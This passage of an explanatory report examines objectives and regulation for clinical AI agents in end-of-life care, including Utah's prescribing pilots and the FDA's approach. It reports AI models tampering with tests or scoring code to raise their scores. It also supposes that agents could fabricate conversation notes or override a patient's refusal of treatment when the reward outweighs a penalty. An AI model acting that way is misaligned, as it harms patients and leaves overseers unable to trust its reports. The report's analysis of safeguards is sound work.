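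That would bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but ask whether doctors were sometimes right when they judged that a patient was dying. A sepsis model trained on deaths alone could not distinguish correct judgments from mistaken ones.

Adding a penalty for unwanted treatment to the survival reward might not protect patients who refuse it. Suppose the penalty is 50 points and vasopressors would raise a patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Ignoring discounting, the higher chance of survival adds 60 points to the expected reward, so overriding the refusal would still produce a net gain of 10 points. Zhao warns against using penalties alone for such exclusions, because a program can violate an exclusion when the gain is larger than the penalty. If a refusal instead removed vasopressors from the agent's possible actions,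 the agent could not choose them, however much they would improve expected survival.

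## Choosing an objective for a clinical agent

If survival is the only reward, a patient who refuses treatment and dies in comfort counts as a failure. An agent that arranges care in serious illness therefore needs a different objective. The harm a bad objective could do depends on what the agent may do without a clinician's approval. In late 2026, a few US companies were starting to get permission for their agents to act without that approval, but for routine prescriptions rather than care near the end of life.

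### Utah's prescribing agents

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (Mello, 2026, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. The agent may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). State and federal laws do not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did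 not plan to intervene.

Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing the agent's decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the next phase, the company will check only 10% of cases. During the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. Doctronic also reports a figure of 97%, counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. This method can only raise the figure, because the second doctors apparently did not check renewals that the first had approved.

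The doctors considered 31% of the agent's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. These overly cautious escalations made up about 9% of all cases, while renewals that the first doctor questioned made up about 6%. Tuning the agent to reduce overly cautious escalations would probably increase questionable renewals, which are more dangerous.

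In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three could eventually operate without human review, as Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes. The acne agent, from Nolla Health, will gain independence in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

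1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the agent prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly.
3. A doctor then reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every escalation or side effect.

To advance, the agent needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic's agent would meet the agreement threshold with its figure of 97% but not with 91%, so the state would need to specify how to count disagreements. The safety target is also weaker than it sounds, because the true rate of serious adverse events could be as high as about 3% even if none of 100 patients has one.

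Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, signed contracts with the state to test AI tools. In earlier cases, the hospital programs that came closest to acting alone each took one fixed step, such as creating a consultation order or notifying an emergency team. An agent that could choose among many steps would need a much better objective, because nobody would have approved each step in advance.

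### The rules regulators are considering

Utah's AI policy office published a draft law on clinical AI on November 24, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarizes the three classes of system it defines. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides it should. A directive system follows a pre-approved protocol and acts before a clinician looks at the case. An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, treat a patient or write a prescription with no "meaningful review". Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, such as Doctronic's.

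Meaningful review requires a clinician to evaluate each patient's specific output before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterward, or reviewing with too little time or information does not count. Neither does letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it, which is how the default referrals at Tennessee Oncology worked. If an AI agent had made those referrals and Utah treated them as clinical actions, the practice would have needed a special agreement.

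The draft would also make whoever controls a directive or autonomous system liable for malpractice as a health care provider. It presumes that clinicians who follow wrong advice met the standard of care unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. Liability may also discourage clinicians from overriding AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A clinician who worries about a jury may accept a doubtful recommendation, so a low override rate would be even weaker evidence of agreement.

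The FDA has not yet settled on an approach. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper rates risk by how independently the AI acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious an error would be (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Among the FDA's examples, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without supervision carries less risk than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke (Innolitics, 2026, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*). The FDA would also test whether agents stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

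The discussion paper is not guidance, but the FDA reportedly plans to draft some over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such rules might cover programs like Stanford's and Penn's.

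The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can override or stop them. These rules don't specify what objective a hospital should give its agent.

### Eight possible objectives

An agent that arranges care for seriously ill patients could pursue any outcome that hospitals and researchers already measure, or some that they rarely measure, but each of these objectives could reward the wrong behavior.

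| Objective | What it could wrongly reward | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | Treating people who have refused | Death records over a fixed period, wherever the patient dies |
| More recorded conversations | Brief talks and notes that nobody uses | Notes, checked by asking patients whether the conversation took place |
| More palliative visits | Visits for people who accept easily but need little | Billing records, plus symptoms before and after |
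| More do-not-resuscitate orders | Pressure on people who want resuscitation | Orders, compared with patients' own accounts |
| Less end-of-life systemic therapy | Withholding drugs from people who would benefit | Treatment and death records, plus a count of everyone who lost treatment |
| Lower spending | Less care of every kind, including care that works | Insurance claims |
| More days at home | Sending people home to families who cannot cope | Days alive outside hospitals and nursing facilities, plus a survey of caregivers |
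| Care that matches the patient's wishes | Avoiding patients who might disagree, or talking them round | Interviews by someone independent, compared with the care given |

Recorded conversations are the easiest to count, but notes can increase without any change in care, as they did at Duke. There is better evidence that palliative visits benefit patients. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which palliative care soon after a diagnosis of metastatic lung cancer improved patients' quality of life and mood. That trial is a good reason to offer visits to similar patients, but not to maximize visits for everyone. An agent could raise the total fastest by choosing the patients who can attend most easily, such as those who live near the clinic and have free afternoons.

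The right number of do-not-resuscitate orders is the number of patients who want one. An agent told to increase or decrease the number of orders has no reason to stop there. The same is true of hospice enrollment and stopping chemotherapy.

Days at home is a better measure than deaths in the hospital or length of stay, because it counts both survival and where the patient spends that time. Suppose a man with a treatable infection could go straight home and live 20 days, or spend 10 days in the hospital and then live 40 days at home. An agent that tried to shorten hospital stays would send him home, while one that tried to maximize days at home would treat him. But the measure gives every day at home the same value, even if he spends it in pain while his exhausted wife looks after him. It also gives no value to days in the hospital, even for a patient who feels safer there.

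The choice of objective also affects which patients an agent helps. One care-management algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. When researchers changed its target, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to Mora-Delgado and colleagues.

### How hospitals can profit from hospice referrals

Lower spending is an especially suspect objective because the hospital may keep part of the savings. In 2023, Newton-Wellesley Hospital, part of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, began a six-month pilot of Radial's Smart Hospice tool. The pilot covered patients in an accountable care organization, a group of providers that can share the savings if its Medicare patients cost less than expected. According to Fierce Healthcare, the health system calculated before the pilot that raising the hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2% would mean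 15 more referrals and save $411,825 a year, or about $27,000 per additional referral.

The tool recommended a consultation for about 137 of 1,522 patients (9%). Forty patients had a palliative consultation in the hospital, and the hospital estimated that it would have missed 17 of them without the tool. The hospital expected to save $850,000 if 13 of the identified patients entered hospice, or about $65,000 per patient, more than twice the earlier estimate. These are projections, and patients who choose hospice may cost less for reasons unrelated to the referral.

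Hospital staff rated recommended patients and considered 92% of them suitable for palliative or hospice screening. The tool only made recommendations, and several care teams decided what to do next. Amy Baughman, a medical director at Mass General Brigham, said the pilot was meant to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. It may well have done so, and saving money does not make a referral wrong. But if the hospital made the savings an agent's objective, that objective would score a patient's enrollment in hospice at tens of thousands of dollars, whether or not the patient wanted it.

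Hospital staff have allegedly faced a similar incentive. NBC News investigated claims that HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, encouraged staff to move more patients into palliative and end-of-life care, which freed beds and improved hospitals' quality scores. Some of its sources said an algorithm at certain HCA hospitals identified candidates by their risk of death. The incentive is plausible because patients who leave for hospice no longer count as deaths in the hospital, so an agent could lower a hospital's recorded mortality without preventing any deaths.

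### Reducing chemotherapy near death by treating fewer people

Penn and Tennessee Oncology both measured systemic therapy in the last 14 days of life. This measure is reasonable for judging a program of conversations, but an agent could reduce such therapy without any conversations.

Suppose 100 patients are each due one dose of chemotherapy today, and 20 of them will die within 14 days whether or not they receive it. A model identifies the 50 patients at highest risk, including 18 of those 20. If the agent withholds treatment from all 50, the number of patients who receive chemotherapy in their last 14 days falls by 90%, from 20 to 2.

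But 32 of the 50 would have lived longer than 14 days, and they lost treatment that might have helped them. The measure omits them because it includes only people who received treatment and died soon afterward.

Suppose clinicians instead talk with the 50 high-risk patients and let them decide. Twelve of the 18 who are about to die choose to stop treatment, as do four of the other 32. Everyone else wants to continue.

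| | Treat everyone | Withhold from 50 | Let patients decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 | 50 | 84 |
| Treated and died within 14 days | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Fall in the count | – | 90% | 60% |
| Treated but would have declined | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanted treatment but did not get it | 0 | 34 | 0 |

Letting patients decide gives everyone the care they want, but it scores worse than withholding treatment. A more accurate model would deny treatment to fewer people by mistake, but it would still deny it to dying patients who wanted it.

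Researchers often report late chemotherapy as a share of patients who died, and an agent scored on that share can even improve its score by causing deaths. If everyone receives treatment and 40 of the 100 patients die within six months, the share is 20 of 40, or 50%. Withholding treatment from the 50 lowers it to 2 of 40, or 5%. If eight more people then die within six months because they did not receive an effective drug, the share falls again, to 2 of 48, or about 4%.

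To detect this, a hospital would need to follow every patient, including untreated patients, from the day of the treatment decision. It could then compare their survival with that of similar patients under usual care and ask whether they had wanted to stop treatment.

### Whether care matches the patient's wishes

Care that matches the patient's wishes is the objective closest to the purpose of these programs. Mora-Delgado and colleagues describe it as the most important outcome in research on serious illness and suggest that AI could help measure it from clinical notes. But they also report that language models sometimes invent details when looking for records of advance care planning. An agent's assessment of its own performance would be especially unreliable if it were based on notes the agent had written.

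Even an accurate measure of whether care matches patients' wishes could encourage an agent to avoid difficult patients. Suppose a hospital asks 60 of 100 patients about their wishes and finds that care matches them in 45 cases, or 75%. If an agent learned to avoid asking the 15 patients whose care did not match, the score would rise to 100% (45 of 45), but those patients would still receive care that didn't match their wishes. The hospital, rather than the agent, therefore has to choose whom to ask, preferably a random sample of all seriously ill patients, including those the agent never contacted.

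An agent could also improve its score by changing patients' wishes instead of their care, much as a preselected option on a form can influence what people choose. If the hospital has no free hospice beds, for example, the agent could steer patients away from hospice. Having a different person ask patients again later, in neutral wording, might reveal some of this influence, but it would not always work, since a patient can sincerely adopt a view that somebody else suggested.

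### Predicting what a patient would want

Some patients are unconscious or too confused to say what they want, and nobody asked them earlier. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical programs that might help. Both would learn from other patients' decisions how preferences vary with health, beliefs and circumstances, and would ask each new user questions to personalize the predictions.

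CareDecider would act as the patient's proxy. In one example, a woman is in a coma after a car accident and has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had signed a form naming CareDecider as her proxy and had told the program that she was strongly religious. The program estimates with 94% confidence that she would want artificial nutrition, partly because 97% of strongly religious users wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, six in 100 such patients would get treatment they did not want, and the program could not identify them from its data.

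PrefList could use the same model, but only to choose questions. It asks a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and when he says no, it asks about a month. His doctors see only his answers. A biased model could still lead PrefList to ask the wrong questions, but it would not decide for him.

The obvious comparison for a program like CareDecider is a patient's relatives, who also make mistakes. McElfresh and colleagues write that human proxies often contradict the patient's wishes, usually by continuing treatment. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies and found that proxies predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. A model might beat that figure without using any information about the individual. If 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a program that predicted refusal for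 everybody would be right 70% of the time and wrong about all 30 who wanted it. In a fair test, researchers would ask patients for their wishes while they could still answer, have relatives and the model predict those answers, and count wrong predictions of refusal separately from wrong predictions of consent.

Even an accurate prediction of a patient's preferences would not settle who should decide. Critics cited by Mora-Delgado and colleagues argue that satisfying a predicted preference is not the same as respecting a person's autonomy. A daughter may guess wrong about her father's wishes, but he may have chosen her because he trusted her to decide, and doctors can ask her to explain her decision. The woman in the example at least signed a form. Without one, a hospital would have only a prediction based on strangers' choices, and it is hard to see why that should give the hospital authority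 over her treatment.

Defenders can reply that a prediction might relieve relatives of a heavy burden, or protect a patient whose family wants something different from what the patient would want. In either case, the family and doctors can consider the prediction as one piece of evidence. Mora-Delgado and colleagues report that a scoping review found the arguments against such predictors currently outweigh those in favor.

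Past decisions also do not reliably show what patients wanted. Patients chose from what their doctors offered, and defaults sometimes influenced their choices. If doctors rarely offered intensive care to people with dementia, a model trained on those decisions might predict that such people do not want it. A hospital that profits from hospice referrals should be particularly reluctant to rely on its own program to determine what patients who have not stated their wishes would choose.

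### Agents that cheat on measured tasks

An agent could make the mistakes above without being dishonest, by doing what its objective rewards. Current agents also sometimes break the rules of a task. In 2025 the research group METR reported that AI models, including OpenAI's o3, had sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the tests or the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

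Programming tests are very different from hospital work, but this behavior shows that a hospital cannot assume an agent will pursue a measured goal honestly. Even an agent that cheated in only 1% of cases would cheat in 100 of every 10,000. An agent rewarded for documented conversations might write up one that never happened, and a clinician who relied on that note could withhold treatment the patient wanted.

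### The case for more autonomy

Clinicians are a bottleneck, and most of Penn's reminders led to no recorded conversation. Mora-Delgado and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that only about 14% of the people who need palliative care worldwide receive it. An agent that waits for busy clinicians to act will leave many of the rest without an offer of palliative care.

Clinicians can also refuse unfairly. One in Tennessee stopped a referral because the patient did not speak English. An agent could arrange an interpreter and let the patient answer. Requiring clinicians to approve every step would give the final say to the people whose habits the program was supposed to correct.

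Supporters of autonomous AI also point out that medicine already has ways to extend independence gradually. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, compares clinical AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who gained acceptance through supervised practice. Utah's staged pilots take a similar approach. The comparison is reasonable for tasks with quick, visible results, such as treating acne, but weaker for end-of-life decisions, because a patient's death after treatment stops cannot show that the decision was wrong.

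### The case for less autonomy

Refusals often reflect facts that the program lacks, as the Tennessee clinicians' comments showed. Prescription renewals raise the same problem. *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, examines whether Doctronic's agent should have to consult the patient's health record. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a drug often takes individual judgment about side effects, overdue tests or changes in the patient's condition. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for its suspension in April 2026.

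Conversations about dying also depend on trust, and a patient may want to hear about palliative care from their own doctor first. Mora-Delgado and colleagues warn of "abandonment by automation", in which a tool meant to save clinicians time ends up removing them from the bedside. This could happen if a hospital uses an agent's calls as a reason to hire fewer nurses.

The Liverpool Care Pathway was a sensible, well-intentioned British framework for looking after dying people, but it contributed to harm when staff applied it as a mandatory protocol. An independent review recommended replacing it with plans based on each person's priorities. An AI agent that always followed a pathway could repeat this mistake in many hospitals at once.

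If an agent offers a palliative visit by mistake, the patient can decline, though the call may cause distress. If it stops an effective drug or enters an unwanted do-not-resuscitate order, the patient may die before anyone notices. Clinicians' lack of time is therefore a good reason to let an agent make offers, but not to let it withdraw treatment.

### Requirements for an agent

A better objective would be the share of all seriously ill patients who have had a real chance to say what they want and are receiving care that fits their answer. Refusals and acceptances would count equally as successes. The hospital would track deaths, days at home, late chemotherapy and spending to detect harm, but would not reward the agent for changing them. This proposal is an inference from the cases, none of which tested an agent with such an objective.

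The evidence for specific safeguards is uneven. Mora-Delgado and colleagues propose 22 requirements for AI in palliative care. By their own grading, only three are supported by randomized or controlled studies, and five are supported only by conceptual arguments. No patients helped write the list. When the researchers checked four published studies against it, none of those that needed to report safeguards against self-fulfilling predictions did so adequately.

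In the table below, "evidence" means that a trial, other data or a proof directly supports the reason for the requirement. It does not mean that anyone has shown the requirement to work for an agent.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Make sure staff have time before the agent makes more offers | Evidence: in the trial of 11 hospitals, 45.4% of default orders were neither cancelled nor completed |
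| Ask for a reason when a clinician stops a step, and let the clinician postpone it | Evidence: the Tennessee comments included missing facts and requests to wait |
| Do not train the agent to treat silence as agreement or refusal | Evidence: most clinicians did nothing at both Penn and Tennessee, whatever the patient needed |
| Test the agent in a randomized trial that follows survival and stopped treatments | Evidence: van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model's AUC can rise while it harms patients |
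| Prevent the agent from editing the records that determine its score | Inference from models' tampering with programming tests |
| Remove refused treatments from the agent's options | Inference: a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty |
| Require a clinician's approval, and the agreement of the patient or proxy, before stopping treatment, entering a do-not-resuscitate order or enrolling someone in hospice | Inference: these steps can be impossible to reverse |
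| Use predicted preferences to choose questions, not to answer them | Inference from the objections about authority |
| Keep the hospital's savings out of the objective | Inference from the hospice incentives |
| Tell patients that a program selected them, and keep a record of its inputs, its advice and the clinician's response | Inference: Public Citizen proposes similar rules for AI-assisted care |

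Hospitals would also need somewhere to report mistakes that staff caught in time. Slides from the State of Utah list the lack of standard reporting for near misses, bias and adverse events as a gap in current regulation. Without such reports, if a doctor at one hospital stopped an agent from calling a recently bereaved family, other hospitals using the same agent would not learn from the mistake.

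Requiring approval for serious steps would bring back some of the delay that autonomy is supposed to remove. A deadline could limit that delay if missing it sent the request to a second clinician instead of letting the step go ahead. If the deadline for approving a palliative visit passed, the agent could ask the patient whether they would like one. Before stopping chemotherapy, it would have to keep looking for a clinician to talk with the patient, however long that took.
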